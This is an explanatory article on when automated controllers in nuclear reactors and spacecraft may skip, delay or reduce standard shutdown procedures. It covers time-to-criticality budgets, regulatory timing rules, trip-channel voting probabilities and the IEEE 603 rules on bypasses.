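# When automated controllers in spacecraft and nuclear plants may override standard shutdown procedures

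## What a standard shutdown is and what it means to override one

A standard shutdown procedure is a written, ordered list of steps that brings a running system to a stable, safe condition. Nuclear power plants and spacecraft have many such procedures, in which people carry out some steps and software carries out others. Separate automatic equipment handles emergencies. A reactor's protection system, which is independent of the equipment that runs the plant, detects dangerous conditions and forces a stop. A spacecraft's fault protection is the software and hardware that detect faults and respond without waiting for commands from the ground. Some plants and spacecraft also have a supervisory controller, software above the basic control loops that chooses among operating modes, procedures or targets.

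Sometimes there is no time to complete every step of a standard shutdown, or following the procedure would do more damage than leaving the system running. An automatic controller may then skip steps and stop at once, delay a stop that the rules require, or cut power only partially. Each of these departures from the standard procedure is an override. Whether an override is a good idea depends mostly on what the missing steps were meant to prevent.

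### A reactor shutdown, step by step

The HTR-PM600 is a Chinese power plant design in which six small reactors supply steam to one turbine. Each reactor heats helium gas, which passes its heat to water in a steam generator. Control rods regulate the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, and pumps control the flow of water, called feedwater, into the steam generator. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong et al., 2026) includes a shutdown test procedure for this reactor. Three graduate students each spent 20 to 40 minutes working through the procedure on a full-scale simulator, in a trial of an AI assistant for control-room operators. The only purpose stated in the procedure is precise control of steam temperature, but its other purposes can be inferred from how such plants work.

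The shutdown begins with an automatic phase, in which the plant's coordinated control system adjusts the reactors and the steam side together to lower power to about 50% of full power. The reduction is gradual because hot metal components that cool too fast shrink unevenly and can crack. *Gas-Cooled Microreactor Direct Turbine Nuclear-Thermal Coupling Simulation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits a much smaller gas-cooled reactor to changes of 50 °C an hour in outlet gas temperature and 5% of full power a minute, because the equipment could not withstand large thermal shocks. Under that power limit, going from full power to half takes at least ten minutes. In the HTR-PM600, a gradual reduction also disturbs the other reactors less, since all six share one network of water and steam. *Multi-Modular Coordination Control of HTR-PM600 Plant* treats feedwater flow and main steam pressure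 as the quantities a controller must regulate across that network.

Next the operators take over. Three times, they reduce the feedwater flow, which makes the steam hotter, and then insert the control rods a little, which makes the steam cooler. In the click-by-click version of the procedure, they type 49, then 48, then 47, down from 50 in the automatic phase, and press the rod-insertion control three times after each change.

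The reason for alternating lies inside the steam generator, where water enters one end of a tube and leaves the other end as steam. *Dynamic Modeling and Load-Following Control of Small Modular Reactors* (2026), a simulation of a small water-cooled reactor, divides such a tube into three stretches:

$$L_1 + L_2 + L_3 = L_T$$

In a once-through steam generator, water warms up over the length $L_1$ and boils over $L_2$, and the steam is heated above the boiling point over $L_3$. The total length $L_T$ is fixed. Cutting the feedwater makes the water boil away sooner, which lengthens $L_3$ and makes the steam hotter, so an operator who made all the cuts before inserting the rods would overheat the tubes. Inserting the rods reduces the heat and shortens $L_3$. If the operator inserted them fully before cutting the feedwater, cool, wet steam would flow towards a turbine built for dry steam. At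 low power, at least in small water-cooled reactors, the flow through the tubes becomes so small that boiling can turn unstable, which is why *Power Rising and Descending Transient for the OTSG of a Small PWR* calls for a planned scheme for reducing power.

The next step is a check of twelve valves, of which three should be closed, eight open and one in automatic mode. The check guards against sending steam or water down a path that somebody has left blocked. At Three Mile Island in 1979, staff had left closed the valves that normally let emergency feedwater reach the steam generators, so when the emergency pumps started, their water could not get through. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020), a computer reconstruction of the accident, includes the closed valves.

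Only after this do the operators connect the shutdown loop, which carries the steam through a moisture separator (a vessel that removes water droplets). They confirm that five more valves are closed, then wait until the steam reaches 571 °C, a pressure of 13.9 megapascals (about 137 times atmospheric pressure) and a flow of 36 kilograms a second. The temperature and pressure are the plant's normal operating values, so the alternating is meant to hold the steam at its usual condition while the flow falls. The operators then open the last valve to 10%, let the pressure settle, and open it the rest of the way, which avoids a sudden surge through the pipes. One inlet valve that must be shut during the earlier check must be open at this stage.

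The process is similarly laborious in pressurised water reactors, the most common type. Operators still start up and shut down these reactors mainly by hand and can miss steps or take wrong ones, according to *Research on the general development method of auto start stop* (2024).

### Powering down a spacecraft

The nearest equivalent aboard a crewed spacecraft is a powerdown, which *Space Vehicle Powerdown Philosophies Derived from the Space Shuttle Program*, by Willsey and Bailey, defines as switching off non-essential electrical equipment. The Shuttle made its electricity in fuel cells, which combine hydrogen and oxygen, and nearly all the heat on board came from making and using that electricity. Crews powered down to reduce heat, conserve hydrogen and oxygen, keep the voltage up, or isolate equipment that had become dangerous.

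NASA wrote most of the lists before flight and ranked them so that a crew wouldn't lose something important while unused laptops were still running. Group A switched off equipment that the crew needed for ascent but not in orbit. Group B could follow Group A and switched off equipment that crews seldom used in orbit. Group C, which also required Group A first, cut power further and accepted slightly more risk, usually to gain extra days when weather delayed a landing. If more cuts were needed, the crew would work through six numbered groups, starting with the lowest number, until power had fallen far enough.

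The harshest list covered the loss of both coolant loops that carried heat out of the vehicle. NASA estimated that the Shuttle's fuel cells would overheat and fail catastrophically after about 120 minutes. The crew had to switch off nearly everything, keep one guidance computer and an intermittent radio, and leave orbit at the first opportunity, even if that meant bailing out and losing the vehicle. Nothing that remained on had a backup. The list left on whatever the crew needed to descend, because the Shuttle could not fly with everything off.

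A powerdown can also include switching things on. When the crew lost the two water loops that cooled the cabin, the procedure had them turn off cabin equipment and turn on other equipment elsewhere, because the fuel cells needed a certain load to run safely. A controller designed only to reduce power use would leave that other equipment off.

### Why the order matters

The fastest way to stop a reactor is a trip, also called a scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Scram* defines it as a sudden shutdown, usually made by rapidly inserting the control rods, that an automatic system or an operator can start. "Trip" is the term used at pressurised water reactors, according to the glossary's entry *Trip, reactor*. A trip ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay.

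Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this decay heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat therefore still produces 70 megawatts just after shutdown, around 20 an hour later and 10 the next day. Touran (2011) gives a starting value of 6–7%, falling below 1% within a day, while Nuclear Power Training's *Reactor Operation Summary* gives 5–6%, with less than 1% left after about an hour. Some of this variation is real, since decay heat depends on how long the reactor ran and at what power. On any of these figures, a large plant still has tens of megawatts of heat to remove after shutdown.

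Cooling therefore has to continue after the chain reaction stops. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the rods end the chain reaction while the turbine machinery and the equipment that carries away its heat keep running. These shut down only when temperatures have fallen far enough, and a passive system then removes the remaining decay heat over the long term. Shutting down in the opposite order would leave a hot core with much less cooling.

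The danger of a badly ordered shutdown depends on the plant's design. In August and September 2023, Tsinghua University's nuclear institute ran tests on the two reactors of the HTR-PM, the demonstration plant that preceded the HTR-PM600. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, reports that decay heat escaped by natural processes alone and the cores did not melt. In a plant like that, a badly ordered shutdown probably threatens the steam generators and turbine more than the fuel. Even so, an emergency shutdown delays the restart of such a reactor, because the steam generator stays hot and operators have to cool it first. Wang, Shi and Zheng (2017) modelled this cooling in *Analysis of Precooling Injection Transient of Steam Generator*.

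Spacecraft pose a different problem because they may have no safe state to stop in. A probe drifting between planets can usually drop into safe mode, a minimal state that maintains power, temperature and communication while the craft waits for instructions. A rocket halfway through its climb has no such state and will fall if its engines shut down. A probe that cuts its engine while braking into orbit may fly past the planet. In these phases, the alternative to continuing is an abort, a dangerous manoeuvre in its own right and not a safe state, which ends the flight or original manoeuvre early and includes crew escape if there is a crew.

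In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes an escalator, which any passer-by can stop at little risk by pressing a red button, from a chemical plant, which needs a "sequenced shutdown". The plant's running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can release them all at once. Machinery standards similarly distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

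Perez's most telling case is the 2013 rail disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. On the evening of July 5, an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine supplying air, the brakes lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down a burning locomotive was sensible in itself, but no one took the other necessary step of securing the train in a way that did not depend on the engine.

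Perez is writing about chemical plants, but the idea also applies to reactors, with one change. Designers want the chain reaction to stop abruptly in an emergency, which is the purpose of the trip. The sequence matters for the equipment around the chain reaction, above all the pumps, valves and steam lines that take the heat away.

### Three kinds of override

An immediate stop skips steps in the standard shutdown. A trip from full power, for example, skips the whole gradual descent in the HTR-PM600 procedure, which saves time but causes thermal stress. Some skipped steps turn out to have been unnecessary. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew and ground controllers shut down the command module and moved the crew to the lunar module in about 90 minutes. NASA later wrote a procedure for the job, which often took two to three hours in simulations. John Aaron, one of the Apollo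 13 flight controllers, said in an interview cited by Willsey and Bailey that the steps you must take are often "a shorter list than the steps you'd like to do". It is hard to know which steps belong on the shorter list before anything goes wrong.

An override can also hold off a required stop, so that the system keeps running when the normal rule would shut it down. Reactor engineers call deliberately blocking an automatic protective action a bypass, and spacecraft engineers call it an inhibit. Designers often attach a permissive, a measured condition that must hold before the equipment allows the bypass. People also use their judgement to hold off stops. After smoke or fire on the Shuttle, the general rule was to end the mission as soon as it was safe. On flight STS-28, a printer cable shorted and gave off smoke and a few burning embers. The crew unplugged it, left it unplugged and completed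 the mission.

A partial reduction replaces the stop with a lower level of operation. It is an override only if it departs from the standard procedure. A controller would be overriding a shutdown in this way if it took the HTR-PM600 down to half power and held it there when the rules called for a full shutdown. On the Shuttle, by contrast, a partial reduction was the standard procedure when one of the two external coolant loops failed. The failure halved the Shuttle's maximum capacity to shed heat, so the crew switched off low-priority equipment until the heat on board matched what the other loop could carry. The cut was modest because the Shuttle normally ran well below its maximum.

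Overrides also differ in when people decide on them. Designers can fix one in advance by giving the protection system a setpoint, the measured value at which an automatic action starts. When the reading crosses the setpoint, the reactor trips without anyone judging the particular situation. The analysis behind such decisions can take years. After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA spent two years reviewing the Shuttle's powerdown procedures with engineers, flight controllers and astronauts.

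An override chosen at the time depends on the judgement of the person or system choosing it. In June 2007, during the Shuttle flight STS-117, computers on the Russian side of the International Space Station failed, and the station lost the thrusters it needed to control its orientation. Flight controllers wanted the docked Shuttle to stay longer, but its stay was limited by oxygen. Within minutes they had worked out how large a powerdown would allow one more day. They took the Group C list of items to switch off and asked every team for changes. They dropped one step because it would have cut off data and commands that the station needed, and the flight director then approved the modified list. Willsey and Bailey say the original list saved time because specialists had already analysed the risks of switching off each item. Since the flight controllers were mostly editing work done in advance,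 the case is a weaker precedent for an automated controller that invents a shutdown sequence from scratch.

Finally, it matters who is overriding what. A machine overrides a procedure when its software departs from the written steps. A human overrides a machine when an operator blocks or reverses an automatic action, or orders a stop that the automatic system has not called for. A machine can also override a human, and Perez points out that certified flight-control systems already do this when they take control from pilots. All three could happen in the HTR-PM600 procedure. If the coordinated control system continued below the preset 50% on its own, the machine would override the procedure. If an operator halted the descent at 70%, a human would override the machine. If the software then resumed the descent despite the operator's action, the machine would override the human.

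## How much time there is and who can act within it

Whether a person or a machine can make an override depends first on speed. Someone or something has to notice the fault, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out before the harm becomes unavoidable. As an inequality:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{margin}} < T_{\text{crit}}$$

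The right-hand side is the time to criticality, which runs from the start of a fault until its harm can no longer be prevented. In a draft handbook on spacecraft fault management, NASA (2012) defines it as the time a failure's effects take to reach a "critical failure effect", one that irrevocably compromises a system objective. Engineers estimate it from physics, such as how fast a tank drains or a temperature climbs. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues describe the two sides of the inequality as a race between the failure's effects and the response. Since neither side has an exact duration, they estimate the probability that the response finishes first.

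Detection time includes the wait for a reading to cross its setpoint, which engineers calculate, and the delay in the sensor, wiring and software, which they can measure on the equipment. Diagnosis means finding where the fault is and what caused it. Engineers measure how long this takes by timing software on test computers and people on simulators. Diagnosis by trial and error can be slow. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft actuator that doesn't respond. The software switches to a backup actuator, then to backup electronics, then to a backup computer, and each wait between switches uses up some of the available time.

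Decision time is close to zero for fixed logic, but for people it includes finding the right procedure and getting approval. Action time includes carrying out the response and waiting for the equipment to have an effect. The margin allows for errors in the other estimates.

Some automated responses don't require a diagnosis. Johnson and colleagues count over 16,000 ways in which parts of the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's rocket for sending crews beyond Earth orbit, can fail. The abort software doesn't have to identify which failure has occurred, because its response is always to abort. An override that stops everything at once can save time in the same way. A controller that delays a stop, or reduces power instead, usually needs more time for diagnosis because it must have enough information about the fault to establish that continuing is safe.

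### The 30-minute rule

Designers of nuclear plants commonly assume that operators will contribute nothing in the first half hour of an accident. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out this assumption in its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), under which automatic equipment should handle any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, with no human help.

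The figure is a convention. ONR says it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would vary with the event and the plant. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a sudden event, when they are stressed, facing many alarms and unsure what is happening, so designers should make the automatic systems large enough to cope alone for a while.

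ONR divides the response into stages. At $T_1$ the control room shows the operators that a safety system is needed. By $T_p$ they have, on a cautious estimate, diagnosed the fault and planned what to do. The analysis may assume manual action only from $T_2$:

$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30\ \text{min},\ T_p)$$

The operators finish at $T_c$, which must come before $T_3$, the last moment the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. The analysis allows 30 minutes for diagnosis and planning even if a crew needs only 12, which leaves 18 minutes of margin. If the crew needs 40 minutes, the analysis allows 40.

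The 30-minute rule restricts what designers may assume, but operators may still act during that time. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, but they should not be able to disable or weaken one that is working correctly while the signal that triggers it persists. ONR also accepts shorter times for some simple tasks away from the control room. For example, a crane driver who sees an alarm only has to stop the crane, whatever the fault.

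The guidance is current, and ONR plans to review it next in November 2029. ONR expects new plants to meet the 30-minute rule as far as is reasonably practicable and judges older ones case by case. The association of western European nuclear regulators, WENRA, also uses 30 minutes in its 2020 requirements for existing reactors, but counts from the event rather than the alarm. If the alarm came ten minutes after the event, operators would then have 20 minutes under WENRA's requirements and 30 under ONR's. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples, which designers must justify for their own reactor.

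### The American standard and the two estimates

The American counterpart is ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, its 1984 edition contained simple timing tests for deciding early in design whether operators could be left to start a safety system or it had to be automatic. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANS, 1994) likewise set minimum response times for reactors cooled by ordinary water. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time needed for manual actions with a deadline. The ANS reaffirmed it on October 4, 2024.

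The NRC began considering a time criterion of its own in 1978. It closed the question in 2000 with no new requirement because, according to the NRC's *Item B-17*, better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

In its guidance for reviewers, the NRC (2016) compares estimates of the time available for operators to act and the time required. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves during the event. Analysts estimate the time required by timing a written sequence of operator steps, using interviews, mock-ups, computer models or past experience. They may also use the method in ANSI/ANS-58.8, but the NRC warns that the time intervals in the edition it cites came from tests on analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones.

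The gap between the two estimates has to cover the uncertainty in both. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the gap is under 30 minutes, the NRC reviews the estimates more closely and expects them to be checked by at least two methods. Unlike ONR's 30 minutes, which is the time before operators start, the NRC's is the time left after they finish.

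Crews then perform the action on a simulator that matches the plant. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. If no manual approach works, the NRC says the designer should consider automation. For actions outside the control room during a fire, the NRC also counts the time to collect tools, reach the equipment and report back. At least one randomly selected crew must demonstrate the whole task, and the plant adds time for anything the demonstration could not reproduce.

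### Distance from Earth

In spaceflight the time to criticality can be far shorter. Prokop, Dorney and colleagues explain in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* that SLS needs automatic fault responses because problems with combustion, steering or propellant mixing spread quickly. They add that this time can be shorter than human reaction time during a launch, which is one reason to automate flight termination.

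Further out, distance takes up much of the budget. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* calculates the one-way delay by dividing the straight-line distance by the speed of light:

$$t_{\text{delay}} = \frac{d}{c}$$

The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a signal takes 1.3 seconds to arrive, and a question and its answer take at least 2.6 seconds. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million km from Earth, so the one-way delay is 3 to 22 minutes and the round trip is 6 to 44 minutes. Chappell, Chai and Rucker (2023) point out in *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay* that the delay during a journey to Mars depends on the route. The Sun can disrupt the link when it is close to the line between the spacecraft and Earth.

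A crew at Mars could not get real-time help from Earth. Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, describe NASA's current operations as almost completely dependent on a ground team working in real time. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, puts that team at about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, with 22 specialties and roughly 660 years of combined console experience. They watch the spacecraft's data, guide the crew through procedures and catch mistakes as they happen. At the longest delay, a warning from the ground would reach the crew 44 minutes after someone threw the wrong switch.

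The ground team also supplies judgement that the written procedures lack. Vera describes them as "one failure deep", so a crew facing two failures at once may have no procedure to follow. Flight controllers ask how long they have before the fault takes effect, what the next worst outcome is, whether several symptoms share one cause, and what other evidence would confirm their diagnosis.

The International Space Station has averaged 1.7 incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis. At that rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five, though this estimate is crude because a Mars ship would be a different vehicle. Its crew couldn't come home early or receive spare parts on the way. Vera expects onboard systems to automate as much as is safe and work with the crew on the rest, while Earth handles whatever is not urgent. The crew would also need a way to inhibit the automation.

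Operators may also run some reactors from another site, a possibility that Green, Morrow and colleagues consider in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*. Signal delay would hardly matter, but the operators would rely on sensors, video and a communication link that could fail. In one version, the reactor would have no full control room, perhaps only a local shutdown panel, and staff might have to travel to the site to use it.

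### Three worked cases

The table below applies the inequality to three faults. In the reactor case, the plant has lost all feedwater, which carries heat away through the steam generators. The 45 minutes start when the crew trips the reactor and come from a scenario in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), which reports on simulator trials with reactor crews. The 30 minutes for diagnosis and decision follow ONR's rule. All other times are illustrative.

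| | Engine fault in ascent | Computer failure during Mars orbit insertion | Loss of reactor feedwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to criticality | 400 milliseconds | 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Detection | 100 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Diagnosis | None, same response to every fault | 10 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Decision | 10 milliseconds | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Action | 200 milliseconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
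| Left for margin | 90 milliseconds | 3 minutes 44 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Who can act | Onboard automation only | Onboard automation, or a crew with one rehearsed action | Control-room crew or automation |

In the ascent case, a person waiting only for a warning light would need about 250 milliseconds to press a button. Detection and action bring the total to 550 milliseconds, which is too slow. At Mars, where the one-way delay is ten minutes, controllers on Earth would learn of the computer failure five minutes after it was too late to fix. The reactor crew has time to act, though the NRC would review a nine-minute margin more closely.

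The reactor crew has 45 minutes if it trips the reactor by hand before the automatic trip, which comes within 50 to 60 seconds, but only 13 minutes if it waits for the automatic trip. This is probably because a reactor at full power quickly boils away the water left in the steam generators, so stopping it slightly earlier saves a lot of water. Under ONR's rule, a designer could not rely on the crew at all in the 13-minute case. Whoever acts first therefore partly controls the time to criticality, and an early stop can allow a slower, better-informed decision.

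### How people perform against the clock

The trials behind the reactor case tested methods for predicting operator errors. Fourteen crews took part in an international study and four in an American one. In both studies, crews that had lost feedwater had to start "bleed and feed", an emergency method of opening relief valves and pumping water directly into the reactor's cooling system.

The researchers made some of the instruments misleading. In the harder international version, crews following the procedure were supposed to begin when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. Two of the gauges had stuck slightly above 12% while the real level was zero, so anyone following the instruction literally would never have begun. In the American version, one backup pump showed full flow, but an open valve was diverting the water away from the steam generators. The control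 room had no indicator for that valve.

The international study included ten observations of the easy version and ten of the hard one. In all of them the crew started bleed and feed no later than 25 minutes after the steam generators had run dry. By the study's own calculation, however, ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 10%. In other tasks, some crews missed the deadline but still completed the job. The researchers had set several deadlines tighter than safety analyses normally do, so a crew could sometimes miss one and still save the plant. Some crews also misread or skipped steps in clearly written procedures.

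In *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* (2020), operators used a simulated robot arm to grasp and dock an object, as astronauts do, with and without time pressure. They did both tasks faster under pressure, and none of four measures of precision, covering distance and angle errors in grasping and docking, changed significantly. Because these operators already knew what to do, the result applies to the action term of the inequality and doesn't show that people can safely hurry a diagnosis.

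Ordinary errors also use up margin when time is short. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) recorded 22 errors in 518 tasks (4.25%), with individual rates from 2.33% to 6.98%. Participants confused display labels such as "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001". The experiment is better evidence about screen design than about deadlines.

The NRC's 1982 analysis of a possible time criterion assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic safety controls would fail once in 10,000. The simulator trials are too small to test these assumptions. If these assumptions are roughly right, operators fail 100 times as often as automation in the first minutes, at least on the tasks it was designed to do.

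### Whether a short time justifies automation

A short time to criticality rules people out, but it doesn't show that a machine can recognise the fault. It also leaves the machine less time to check whether a sensor has failed. The usual argument, that a machine should act if people are too slow, is therefore incomplete. In its requirements for crewed spacecraft, NASA acknowledges that some catastrophic faults cannot be detected or isolated in time.

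A simple way to check a reading is to take it again. If each reading has a chance $p$ of being badly wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of $n$ wrong readings in a row is

$$P_{\text{false}} = p^n$$

In the ascent case, 100 milliseconds would allow five readings taken 20 milliseconds apart. If one reading in 100 is wrong and the errors are independent, all five would be wrong once in ten billion tries, compared with once in 100 for a controller that has time for only one reading. Repeated readings don't help with a stuck sensor, because its errors are not independent. The two stuck gauges in the feedwater trial would have shown the same false level however often the crews checked them, so the crews needed other evidence, as an automated controller would.

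Johnson and colleagues explain that moving the setpoint closer to normal readings catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms, while moving it further away misses more failures. A better option is to have software identify and exclude faulty sensors. The SLS team compared its abort triggers with and without several such checks and found some very valuable and others less so. Each check takes milliseconds, so in a system this fast, its benefit has to justify the delay.

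NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, had software that worked within such limits. During the descent, it compared photographs of the ground to estimate sideways speed, so that rockets could correct for wind before the airbags hit. Controllers on Earth were too far away to help. According to Prokop and colleagues, the software had to finish within 20 seconds. It could fail to give an estimate up to 10% of the time, but fewer than 0.1% of its attempts could produce a wrong one, because a wrong correction might wreck a landing that would otherwise have succeeded. The designers gave it four chances to produce a reliable estimate and had it report nothing if all four failed.

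## Reactor trips, bypasses and partial power reductions

Reactor designers guard against false readings by measuring each important quantity with several separate instruments and designing the reactor to trip when enough of them agree. A trip is itself an override, and designers specify it in great detail, along with when somebody may block it and when a smaller cut in power is enough.

### From the sensor to the rods

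A pressurised water reactor has a tank called the pressurizer, which keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. In the EPR, a large Franco-German design, that pressure is 155 bar (Di Gennaro and Castillo, *Analysis of the dynamics of supervision, control and protection systems*, 2011). If the turbine suddenly stops taking steam, the water heats up and expands, which raises the pressure.

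Safety analysts calculate the highest reading at which a trip would still come in time, allowing for delays in the equipment. They then set the trip below that limit to allow for instrument error:

$$S = L - U$$

Here $S$ is the setpoint, $L$ is the analysts' limit and $U$ is the largest error they expect from the instrument. For example, if the limit were 168 bar and the error 3 bar, the trip setpoint would be 165 bar.

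Many plants have four pressure sensors, each feeding its own electronics. Engineers call each sensor and its electronics a channel, and give each channel its own power supply and cable route so that one fire or short circuit can't disable two of them. A channel votes to trip if its pressure reading is above the setpoint. When two of the four vote to trip, the logic opens the trip breakers, the switches that carry current to the magnets holding up the control rods. The magnets release the rods, which fall into the core, usually within two or three seconds. In a boiling-water reactor, where the water boils inside the reactor vessel, the rods enter from below, so high-pressure water drives them up.

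A power failure also releases the magnets, so the rods fall without any signal. Under NRC guidance for research reactors and isotope facilities, control equipment should be fail-safe in this way, going to a safe state when it loses electricity, and no single failure should prevent a safe shutdown. The safe state may be less obvious for a valve in a cooling pipe than for control rods.

### Counting the votes

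Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of failing to vote when the danger is real, and that the channels fail independently. Two-out-of-four voting misses the danger only if at least three channels fail. With $p = 0.01$, the probability is

$$P_{\text{miss}} = 4p^3(1-p) + p^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 4 in a million. Suppose also that each channel has a 1% chance of voting to trip for no reason during some fixed period. A false stop then needs at least two false votes:

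$$P_{\text{false}} = 6p^2(1-p)^2 + 4p^3(1-p) + p^4 \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-4}$$

which is about 590 in a million.

Now a technician bypasses one channel to test it, leaving two-out-of-three voting. Two failures among the remaining three are enough to miss a real danger, and two false votes are enough to cause a false stop. Both probabilities are the same:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-4}$$

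Missed stops have risen from 4 to about 300 in a million, and false stops have fallen from about 590 to 300. If the technician instead set the fourth channel to vote permanently to trip, one more vote would stop the reactor. Missed stops would then fall to 1 in a million, but false stops would rise to nearly 30,000.

| | Missed stops per million real demands | False stops per million periods | Missed stops if 5% of failures are shared | False stops if 5% of failures are shared |
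|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of four | 4 | 590 | 503 | 1,030 |
| One channel bypassed (two out of three) | 300 | 300 | 770 | 770 |
| One channel set to "trip" (one out of three) | 1 | 29,700 | 501 | 28,700 |

Because real demands for a trip are rare, the figures for missed and false trips have different denominators and cannot be added together or compared directly.

A bypass that raises the chance of a missed stop 75-fold doesn't last long. According to NRC guidance, when a plant loses required redundancy through a fault or maintenance, its operators have a specified time to act before they must put the plant into a safe condition. If one channel is out of service 1% of the time, the average chance of a missed stop is about 7 in a million.

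### Shared causes of failure

The 4-in-a-million figure depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. All four can have the same software flaw, or one badly calibrated test instrument can put them all out of adjustment. In the last two columns of the table, each channel still fails 1% of the time, but 5% of those failures affect every channel at once. These shared failures alone cause 500 missed stops in a million, and no voting scheme can prevent them. Bypassing a channel then raises missed stops by only about half, from 503 to 770, because the four channels already gave much less protection than the first calculation suggested.

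The 5% is illustrative and hard to measure because shared failures are rare, but they do happen. In February 1983, automatic trip signals twice reached the trip breakers of unit 1 at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and the breakers did not open. The two breakers were in series, so opening either one would have stopped the reactor. The NRC's report on the wider implications of the failures traced them to poor maintenance and to the same part in both breakers, a small device that should have released the breaker when its voltage disappeared. The sensors and voting logic had worked. Operators stopped the reactor from the control room, within about half a minute on the second occasion, because the manual switch also triggered a different release mechanism in the same breakers.

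This remedy, which engineers call diversity, uses two different ways of doing one job because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. In 1984 the NRC required plants to add equipment, separate from the trip system, to deal with a failure to trip.

Digital systems have made the problem more pressing because identical channels usually run identical software. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, would require designers to address shared failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. Designers could choose the method, and they could help justify a design with an analysis showing that a shared failure is very unlikely or would do little harm. How much diversity a plant needs therefore depends partly on an estimate like the 5% above.

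### The rules for blocking a protective action

The main American rules for overrides of this kind are in IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The 2009 edition has separate clauses on operating bypasses, maintenance bypasses, setpoints and the completion of protective actions (IEEE, 2009).

The completion clause requires any protective action to run to completion, whether a person or a machine started it. Returning the equipment to normal requires a separate, deliberate action by an operator. Without this rule, the system might cancel a trip halfway through if the pressure dipped below the setpoint after the rods started to fall.

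An operating bypass blocks a protective action that would interfere with a particular phase of operation, such as startup. The equipment allows the bypass only when a condition called a permissive is met. In many Westinghouse reactors, for example, one trip stops the reactor at 25% power to catch a runaway power increase during startup. Operators must block this trip to go above 25%, and they can do so only after at least two of four power channels read above 10%, where other trips cover the reactor. If three of the four channels later fall below 10%, the trip is restored automatically.

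If a permissive is lost while a bypass is active, IEEE 603 requires the system to remove the bypass, restore the conditions that made it permissible, or carry out the protective action. Designers can choose which of these the system does, but an alarm alone is not enough. The standard's predecessor, IEEE 279, required automatic removal of the bypass.

A closed valve can also be a bypass. Some reactors have tanks of emergency water that empty into the cooling system when its pressure falls. Operators shut the valves on these tanks during a normal shutdown to keep the water out. NRC guidance treats the closed valves as operating bypasses because they prevent the tanks from supplying emergency water, so the rule on automatic removal applies to them too. Defining a bypass by its effect on the protection is sensible, and the definition would also cover a software setting.

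Maintenance bypasses, like the one in the voting example, are instead allowed only if the remaining equipment can still perform the safety function, in most arrangements even if one more part fails. Two-out-of-three voting meets this requirement because any one of the three channels can fail and the other two will still trip the reactor.

IEEE standards are voluntary until a regulator adopts them. The NRC incorporates IEEE 279 and IEEE 603 by reference in 10 CFR 50.55a(h), and the requirements for a plant depend on its age. Plants with construction permits issued between January 1, 1971 and May 13, 1999 must meet either IEEE 279 or the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. Protection systems in older plants must match their licensing basis or meet the 1991 edition. Applications filed since May 13, 1999 must meet the 1991 edition.

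The proposed rule would adopt the 2018 edition. In a draft, NRC staff made it optional for older plants and mandatory for applications filed after the rule takes effect. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave October 26, 2026 as the target date for publishing the final rule. The 1991 edition stays in force until a final rule replaces it.

A plant can already ask the NRC to approve an alternative to these requirements if it would be acceptably safe, or if compliance would cause hardship without a matching gain in safety. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would also let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria, the NRC's basic design requirements for reactors, without a formal exemption. These departures happen at the design stage and are separate from an operator's legal authority to break a licence condition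 during an emergency.

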